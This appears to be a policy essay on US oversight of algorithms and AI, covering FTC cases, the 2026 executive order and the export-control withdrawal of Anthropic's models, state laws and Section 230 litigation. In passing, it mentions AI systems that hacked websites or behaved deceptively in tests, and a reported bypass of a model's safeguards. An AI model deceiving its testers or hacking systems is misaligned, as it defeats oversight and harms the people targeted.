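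Deletion can hurt a company more than a modest fine, since the company loses both the improperly obtained data and what it built with them. Deletion would not help much with the video app, which may have obtained all its data lawfully.

In December 2023, the FTC alleged that the drugstore chain Rite Aid had acted unfairly by using facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters without taking reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy. Employees had followed, searched or accused customers whom the system matched wrongly. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and had to delete the images it had collected, along with algorithms built from them.

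In its case against Rite Aid, the FTC treated the failure to test an algorithm as part of an unfair practice, but Rite Aid settled and no court ruled on the theory. The FTC also had customers who could describe being accused of theft, whereas a teenager who stays up later than usual may not connect the late nights with their feed.

Since then, the agency has become more reluctant to bring unfairness cases about AI. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) describes a 2024 order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. Rytr accepted the order, which banned it from offering that service, but the commissioners set it aside on December 22, 2025. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel those that unduly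 burdened AI innovation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

The commissioners also objected on legal grounds, finding that the original complaint had not alleged enough facts to show that injury was likely and had ignored obvious benefits. That criticism is reasonable in a case about what customers could do with a tool. But Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will now require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power, and in a case about a feed, that is usually the hardest evidence to get.

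The reversal also makes consent orders look less durable, because new commissioners can undo what their predecessors obtained. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Democrats questioned the two remaining commissioners about their commitment to independent enforcement (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*).

### The inquiry into companion chatbots

Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer chatbots, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner. It asked how they evaluated the safety of chatbots acting as companions, limited harm to children and teenagers, told users and parents about the risks, and made money from engagement.

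Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) in June that such a study usually takes about five years. He had chosen only a few companies so that the report would come out before the industry changed much, and he expected to publish it "sometime next year". The companies were cooperating and had begun sending data. Even on this faster schedule, the report will appear more than a year after the orders, and it cannot by itself require a company to change anything.

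Ferguson said he didn't want to "learn about the market through enforcement" and would rely on existing law against deception, unfairness and false advertising. Studying the market before suing makes sense, because a badly chosen first case could produce a court ruling that hampers later ones. But families had already filed at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies by then, according to MLex, and children continue to use the chatbots while the FTC studies them.

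The October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest less patience, at least with AI systems that have hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. That month the FTC (2026) also ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to supply information about personalized prices and pay. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that the agency had asked in July for comments on a policy statement about AI chatbots, in response to concerns about political bias.

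The FTC has also looked at feeds. In June 2025 it held a workshop called "The Attention Economy", where speakers discussed addictive design and possible remedies such as age verification. A workshop can help the agency find witnesses and ideas for cases, but it imposes no duties on companies.

### Agencies for particular sectors

Other federal agencies have clearer authority over some algorithms, because Congress has told them what kind of harm or product to look for.

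| Area | Main agencies | What they can do about an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and bank regulators | Make lenders give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when a model made the decision, and act against discrimination |
| Hiring | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Act against employers whose screening software discriminates illegally |
| Housing | Department of Housing and Urban Development and Justice Department | Act against discrimination in tenant screening and housing advertisements |
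| Medical software | FDA | Require evidence before sale for many programs meant to diagnose or treat disease |
| Cars | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Investigate driving software and order recalls, though it does not approve cars before sale |

Agencies occasionally use these powers against a platform's ranking algorithm. In June 2022 the Justice Department settled a case against Meta over the algorithm that chose which users saw housing advertisements. The department alleged that the algorithm relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Fair Housing Act allowed, and agreed to build a system to narrow the gap between the audience eligible to see an advertisement and the audience that saw it. An outside reviewer would check the results.

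The government can therefore make a platform change its ranking and measure whether the change worked. It could do so in this case because it had a statute that specified the harm, and people could count who had seen the advertisements. Some of these cases have since become harder to bring, because in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases that rest on unequal effects alone. Unequal effects are often the easiest sign of discrimination to detect in an algorithm that nobody designed to discriminate.

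A company can also stay outside a sector agency's authority by marketing its product for a different purpose. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression may be a medical device, but one sold as a friend usually is not, even if depressed people talk to it regularly. Congress widened this gap in 2016, when it changed the legal definition of a medical device to exclude software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease.

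These agencies leave social media feeds, video recommendations, companion chatbots and general assistants mostly to the FTC. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST tests AI models by agreement with their developers but does not supervise feeds.

### Staff and money

For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave the FTC $383.6 million. The FDA could spend $7.069 billion, about 18 times as much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The FDA's program for medical devices and radiation-emitting products alone had $914 million, more than twice the FTC's budget.

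The FTC also has far fewer staff than the FDA. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* requested 1,100 full-time posts, and Congress later approved the budget it proposed. For 2027 the agency asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 posts, 583 of them for consumer protection. Food Safety Magazine reported that the FDA requested 4,049 posts for its food program alone.

The FDA does much more routine work, including reviewing products and inspecting factories, so the FTC would not need 18 times its current budget to supervise feeds. But the FTC has 583 consumer protection posts to cover robocalls, fake debt relief, gym memberships and most other consumer markets. In fiscal year 2025, it filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal court and nine administrative complaints, and checked compliance in more than 360 matters.

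Congress keeps adding to the agencies' work. Since May 2026, the FTC has enforced a requirement that platforms remove certain sexual images within 48 hours of a victim's request. A bill from four senators would add disclosure duties for some AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

The two agencies also raise money differently. Slightly more than half of the FDA's 2026 budget comes from fees on the industries it regulates, so drug companies help pay for the reviewers who read their applications. The FTC collects fees from merging companies and telemarketers, but it collects none from platforms for examining their feeds.

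### The video app at the FTC

Suppose the video app gives watch time more weight, and parents start to complain a month later. Their reports go into a database that received more than 9 million reports in the 2025 fiscal year. The parents don't mention the weight, because they can see only that their teenagers are tired. The FTC might take six months to notice a pattern, or less if an employee or reporter explains what happened. Its lawyers then send a civil investigative demand and negotiate its scope with the company, which hands over its records during the next six to nine months.

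The FTC could learn more from the A/B test than the company did, because the engineers had compared only total daily use and the app's logs also record the time of day. The FTC's economists could compare how much teenagers in the two groups watched after midnight. Because the test was randomized, a clear difference would be good evidence that the new weight caused it.

The FTC would still have to show that the extra viewing replaced sleep and that the loss was a substantial injury. Small harms to many people can qualify as substantial, but the company never measured sleep, and a survey a year later would be weak evidence. The company would argue that teenagers could close the app, that their parents could set time limits, and that people watched more because they liked the videos. The FTC could answer that users did not know about the change and that teenagers have trouble stopping late at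 night. A deception case would be easier if the company had advertised the feed as good for sleep, but it did not.

The case would probably fail at this point, about 15 months after the launch and before the FTC had filed a complaint. The FTC's lawyers would have no false statement to cite and only indirect evidence of injury. They would also need votes from commissioners who set aside the Rytr order partly because the complaint in that case had not shown that injury was likely.

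If the commissioners proceeded, a settlement might take another six months. The Facebook settlement came 16 months after the FTC confirmed it was investigating, and the agency already had an order to enforce. A company that fought the case through the administrative trial and appeals could add two or three years.

At the end, the company would owe no fine for the original change. The order might require the company to test future ranking changes for their effect on teenagers' late-night use, and the company would face penalties only if it disobeyed. The order would bind that company alone, so a competing app could keep using the same weight.

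## How the White House and the states act without an agency

The FTC is slow partly because Congress made it follow long procedures. The White House has used faster tools. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to take two AI models off the market in one evening, and OpenAI then limited the release of another model at officials' request. Congress had passed no law requiring a license to release an AI model. State legislatures have passed their own laws, some of which cover the chatbots and feeds that these federal actions did not address.

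### Testing by agreement

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models to CAISI, NIST's testing unit, before release, and other leading developers joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's agreements with the two companies did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

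CAISI can't demand access to a model, delay its release or fine its developer. It could publish its findings, but that may have ended. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed unnamed sources' claim that the administration had told a testing body affiliated with the Commerce Department, apparently CAISI, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

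### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump signed an executive order in response on June 2. He had postponed an earlier ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

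*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public could wait longer, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

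All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme could miss dangers if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short.

Officials finished the detailed framework by their August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had read it or when companies would start using it. By September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the large companies had seen it while most developers of open-source models had not.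 The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for key documents and reached an agreement with the administration, but in November the administration declined to hand them over, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Keeping a hacking test classified makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass a public one. The government could still publish the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review, as Tech Policy Press suggests. A small developer could then at least find out whether the framework applied to it.

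### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

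Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export license requirement on one company immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick relied on a power to set temporary controls on technology essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that might help foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

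The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn it into a cyber weapon. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

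Outsiders can't settle this without the government's evidence. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, and the company said officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so voluntary testing had not protected the company from a sudden withdrawal. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year and the two were still in court over the label.

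The legal basis for the letter was also doubtful. Fable's users receive its answers but never the model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if they already covered it. The department could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled programs, even though people can reverse-engineer them.

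An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but Anthropic chose to negotiate, according to HSF Kramer (2026). On June 26 the government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Lutnick wrote, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on July 1, but Mythos remained limited to approved US organizations.

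### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

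In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He had made the argument earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where he is a vice president. He argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion.

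The order's disclaimer does not refute this, because it applies only to one section of the order, which it states does not authorize mandatory licensing. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Lutnick used one of them. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that rejecting preclearance means nothing if officials can impose severe restrictions on a model after its release whenever they are spooked.

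A license is official permission that the government can refuse or withdraw. By that standard, Anthropic was subject to licensing for about two and a half weeks, because the letter legally required a license for foreign users. OpenAI had no such duty but waited for permission anyway. It may have had other reasons to cooperate, although the timing makes Conner's explanation plausible.

These two cases may not amount to a licensing system. Both happened within a single month, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. A licensing system would normally apply the same test to similar products. The secret framework may do this, but only people who have read it can check.

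### What a regulator created by statute would add

Anthropic had no published standard to meet, whereas the FDA tells a drug company what its application lacks. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Four House members from both parties had already sent a letter asking whether the department would use public rulemaking if it meant to apply such controls generally, citing the export statute's provision on the subject (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, 2026).

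A company also has few ways to appeal. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and the export control statute exempts most decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A company can still argue that an official exceeded the powers Congress granted, as Anthropic's customer did, but a lawsuit can easily outlast the restriction. A statute could instead put the burden of proof on the government. Under a proposal in War on the Rocks, officials would need an independently validated finding and a written decision, and an order would lapse if they missed their deadlines.

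These procedures would take time, and if a model could help a foreign power attack hospitals or banks, a government that had to wait for a hearing might act too late. That is a good argument for an emergency power, but Congress could limit it to a few weeks and require the government to give reasons and undergo a prompt review. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

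The executive branch's approach also covers only a small part of what AI does. The classified test measures hacking ability. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) objects that the order leaves out algorithms used in lending, hiring and health care, where researchers have documented unequal effects. The order also leaves out feeds and companion chatbots, so the video app could double its weight on watch time and still fall far outside the definition of a covered frontier model.

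### What the states do

States can pass laws on these subjects unless Congress stops them, and Congress has been fighting over whether to do so. The June order does not try to override state laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The closest thing to a dedicated regulator is the California Privacy Protection Agency, which the state's voters created in 2020. The agency, governed by a five-member board, writes rules, audits companies and imposes fines. In September 2025 it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million for privacy violations. But its job is to protect personal data. Its rules on automated decisions cover matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, and do not cover how a platform chooses which video to show next. An earlier draft would have covered some targeted advertising, but the board dropped that part after businesses and the governor objected to the rules' breadth.

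| Law | Who enforces it | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | California Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general | About $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional or involving children, adjusted for inflation | In effect since January 2026; main duties for automated decisions start in January 2027 |
| California's SB 53, on frontier models | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In effect since January 2026 |
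| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | People harmed by a violation, who can sue | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | In effect since January 2026; annual reports start in July 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier models | Attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
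| New York's SAFE for Kids Act, on feeds | Attorney general | Up to $5,000 per violation | Signed in June 2024; limits start 180 days after final rules |
| California's SB 976, on feeds | Attorney general | Civil suit by the state | Signed in September 2024; companies have challenged it in court; age checks start in January 2027 |

SB 53 turns some of AI companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in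 annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The office in New York's Department of Financial Services is supposed to assess large developers and publish annual reports. Its staff could come to understand the industry and keep watching it between scandals, which may be hard for an attorney general's office with many other duties. Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

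California's SB 243 deals with more ordinary harms. Operators of companion chatbots must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be fooled, and they must have a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a restriction on reward techniques that encourage excessive use, so a company that meets the other requirements can still train a chatbot to keep people talking.

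New York and California restrict what they call "addictive feeds", roughly those that select posts using data about the user. A platform needs a parent's consent to show one to a minor, and both states limit notifications at night. Virginia instead set a default limit of one hour a day on social media for users under 16. None of these laws requires officials to understand a company's ranking formula. That makes them easier to enforce, but it also means that nobody learns whether a particular formula does harm.

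### How much of the gap this fills

The regulatory gap is smallest for frontier models. Federal officials have shown that they can stop a release, and California can punish a developer that breaks its own published safety plan. But federal officials have no public standards for using this power, and the state laws give no one the power to approve a model. A developer could therefore comply fully with California law, and federal officials could still block its model by letter.

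State laws give chatbot users some protection, but mostly to minors in the states that have passed them. California's SB 243 relies partly on private lawsuits, which require a family to discover the violation, connect it to an injury and find a lawyer. No one routinely inspects how companies train chatbots to hold users' attention, and the FTC is studying only a few companies.

Adults who use feeds get almost nothing from either substitute. SB 976 could fully prevent the video app's problem for a 15-year-old in California whose parents have not agreed to a personalized feed, because the app would have to choose videos without using data about her. If her parents agree, the company can weight watch time however it likes, and no state official would compare how late the two groups in its A/B test stayed up.

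## What the courts allow a regulator to do

Platforms challenge most laws and lawsuits about their feeds by citing the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Congress could amend Section 230 in the bill that created a regulator, but the First Amendment would bind the agency whatever the bill said. Supreme Court rulings that limit federal agencies in general would also affect how Congress had to write the bill and how independent the agency could be.

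### Hosting a post and recommending it

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it after a state court held that the operator of a message board could be liable for its users' defamatory posts. The exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law, but not the FTC's ordinary civil cases. If someone posts a lie about a neighbor on a video app, the neighbor can sue that person but not the app. Courts disagree about whether Section 230 still protects the app if it recommends the lie to other users.

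In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held in *Force v. Facebook* that recommending content is part of publishing it. The plaintiffs claimed that Facebook had given Hamas a platform that helped it attack Americans. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) recounts the court's reasoning that websites have always decided where posts appear and who sees them, so Section 230 covers those decisions. Every service has to put posts in some order, so Section 230 would protect very little if it stopped applying whenever a service did so.

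The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). A family whose daughter died in the 2015 Paris attacks had sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Two of the three judges on the appeals panel had argued that Section 230 should not protect recommendations, and Brookings' *The Supreme Court and social media platform liability* said the Court was highly likely to narrow the statute. Instead, the Court found that the family had little or no plausible claim. It therefore declined to address Section 230, as AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* notes.

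The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, then ruled against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024). According to the complaint, TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. The challenge encourages people to choke themselves until they pass out, and Nylah died after copying it. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the previous month that had described curated feeds as the platforms' own expression. The judges reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's own speech, Section 230 does not cover it, because the statute protects a company only from liability for other people's speech.

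The decision let the mother's lawsuit continue but did not find TikTok liable. The Third Circuit noted that TikTok might have looked more like a repository of videos if Nylah had searched for this one herself. Goldman objected in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* that holding the wrong party liable does not serve justice. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) supported the result but not the court's reasoning.

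That reasoning is open to doubt. A newspaper's opinion page expresses its editor's choices, but other people write the columns. A feed could likewise be TikTok's expression under the First Amendment while each video in it remains information from someone else, which is what matters under Section 230. Judge Matey, who agreed with only part of the decision, relied on the statute instead. He thought Section 230 protected TikTok for hosting the videos but not for recommending ones it knew could be harmful.

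Meta counts eight appellate courts that apply Section 230 to design choices and four that do not. The count comes from a litigant and includes cases on subjects as different as anonymous posting and maps of locksmiths. One of the eight decisions may be overturned. It rejected claims that social media had radicalized the gunman who attacked a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, and the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes the appeal before New York's highest court. But in April 2026 a federal appeals court in San Francisco still followed the majority view, holding that Section 230 barred a suit over anti-Rohingya posts on Facebook, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026).

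A 2026 ruling by the highest court in Massachusetts would help a case against the video app. The court held that Section 230 applies only when a claim both concerns publishing and blames the harm on the published content. The state could therefore sue Meta over how and for how long its apps show posts, as long as the posts themselves were not the source of the harm. A claim over lost sleep fits this ruling well, because a teenager who watches cooking videos until 2 a.m. is as tired as one who watches anything else. In August, Meta asked the US Supreme Court to reverse a similar ruling from Nevada, and MLex (2026) reported another petition against the Massachusetts decision.

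### The verdicts of 2026

Lawyers for injured users had already begun to sue over design rather than content. In the first of their test cases to reach a jury, a 20-year-old Californian known as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming her (Education Week, 2026). The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

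In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused the companies a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content she viewed (The American Bazaar, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

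The appeals will test whether design can be separated from content. Autoplay keeps people watching only if some of the videos interest them. A plaintiff who blames her depression on what she saw while scrolling is also making a claim about content, even if her complaint describes it as a claim about design. A claim based on the hours she lost would be easier to separate from content, though the damages would probably be smaller.

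A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. In August, after a second phase of that trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million, most of it for treating young people, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). He found that Meta had created a public nuisance, a category that traditionally covers harms such as pollution. His order also includes five years of monthly limits on teenagers' use, restrictions on notifications and safeguards for AI chatbots, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. Meta said it would appeal.

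A regulator might issue orders like these, but they come from one judge and apply to one company in one state. Meta agreed to a much broader set on August 26, when it settled with 47 states for about $17 billion in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that Meta must also hire an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" who can talk to the states' attorneys general. A federal judge has approved Meta's duties to its auditor, whereas Anthropic could decide what METR saw and published.

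Two weeks before the settlement, Meta lost a chance to delay such trials. A trial judge had refused to dismiss claims on Section 230 grounds, and Meta wanted to appeal immediately. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so Meta had to wait for a final judgment. EFF, a digital rights group, called the result absurd, citing the statute's language that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. The Ninth Circuit did not decide which design claims Section 230 allows, and the trial judge had already found that Section 230 barred some of them.

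### When a feed counts as speech

Amending Section 230 would leave the First Amendment dispute unresolved. *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not alter those choices to achieve a better balance of opinions. Justice Alito called that part of the opinion nonbinding, but lower courts have relied on it.

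The Court expressly left open the status of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that an algorithm may express nothing if it simply gives people whatever it predicts they will like. The video app's formula comes close, because neither likes nor watch time reflect the company's opinion of the videos. The app also removes threats and other material under its written rules, which looks much more like editing. A law that limited only the weight on watch time would therefore have a better chance in court than one that told the app what to remove.

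If such a feed is not the company's own speech, the company has a weaker First Amendment defense under *Moody*, but the Third Circuit's reason in *Anderson* for denying it Section 230 protection no longer applies. A platform with strong editorial views would have a stronger First Amendment defense but could lose Section 230 protection.

Even if a feed is speech, a law regulating it can survive a First Amendment challenge. Courts usually strike down a law that targets speech for its content unless the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law that applies regardless of content faces an easier test, and a law about conduct that expresses nothing barely raises a First Amendment question.

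Courts have applied these tests to addictive features with different results. In 2025 the federal appeals court in San Francisco struck down a part of California's feed law that required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, because it singled out one kind of content. The court left the law's limits on personalized feeds in place. It said that whether a feed is expressive depends on the facts about each platform, which the industry group that sued had not supplied. Nevada's highest court went further and held that features that "shape an addictive user experience" do not raise the First Amendment question. The New York court in the Buffalo case took nearly the opposite view, holding that every way of displaying posts involves editorial judgment.

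A design choice can be a company's own without expressing anything, such as how often it makes a phone buzz. Meta disputes this, objecting that Nevada treated the company's design choices as its own to avoid Section 230 and then denied that they were expressive to avoid the First Amendment. Meta's historical objection is harder to answer. It compares endless scroll to a newspaper adding another section, and points out that earlier generations had the same worries about dime novels, radio dramas and comic books. Nobody has shown courts a long tradition of punishing publishers for making their work hard to put down. But a newspaper doesn't rearrange itself for each reader every few seconds, and *Moody* leaves room to argue that this difference matters.

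### Forced disclosure and chatbots

A regulator also needs information from companies, but forcing them to disclose it can violate the First Amendment. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has been able to make businesses disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell, unless the requirement is unjustified or too burdensome. A California law went further by requiring platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on controversial subjects. The state later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

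An agency would therefore run less legal risk by asking the video app for its ranking weights and A/B test results than by asking how much of the feed is "harmful". Requiring confidential reports to the agency would probably also be less risky than requiring public ones, though the courts haven't settled how much difference confidentiality makes.

Courts have decided even less about chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit against Character.AI to continue. A mother had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with the company's chatbots for months, died by suicide. The company argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what its chatbots write. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

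Listeners have their own rights, and people use chatbots to get information and ideas, but no person chooses a chatbot's exact words. A developer that trains its model on written principles, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, can compare them to the editorial standards in *Moody*. Its claim to protection may therefore be stronger than that of a company that trains a companion chatbot only to prolong conversations. Section 230 would probably help either company less than it helps the operator of a feed, because a chatbot composes its replies rather than just passing on what others wrote.

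### What an agency can decide without Congress

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes under an old statute, arguing that nicotine met the legal definition of a drug. The Supreme Court rejected the claim five to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), concluding that Congress had not meant to give the agency power over such an important industry so indirectly. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009.

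The Court has since turned this approach into the major questions doctrine. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency must show that Congress clearly authorized it before it decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. If the FTC tried to license every large feed under its 1938 power over unfair practices, it would very likely lose in court. The doctrine is much less of an obstacle to a new agency whose statute plainly gives it that authority.

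*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller decisions as well. It ended a 40-year practice in which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. In January 2025 an appeals court relied on the decision to strike down net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The Federal Communications Commission had changed its position several times on whether its statute allowed such rules, and the judges no longer had to defer to its latest reading.

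Congress can still leave details to an agency, but the statute has to say so. Suppose a statute bans "manipulative ranking" without defining the term or telling the agency to define it. The video app could ask a judge to decide that a weight on watch time is not manipulative, and the agency's expertise would count only as far as it persuaded the judge. If the statute instead told the agency to define by rule which ranking practices cause minors to lose sleep, the judge would mainly check whether the rule stayed within those limits and was well reasoned. Writing the more specific statute takes more agreement in Congress.

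### A new commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A clear statute would not make the agency independent, now that the president can fire FTC commissioners at will. A trial judge had ordered Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter's reinstatement, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order because the 1935 precedent concerned the FTC itself. The Supreme Court suspended the order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of six, reasoned that a president must be able to dismiss the officials who use executive power. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

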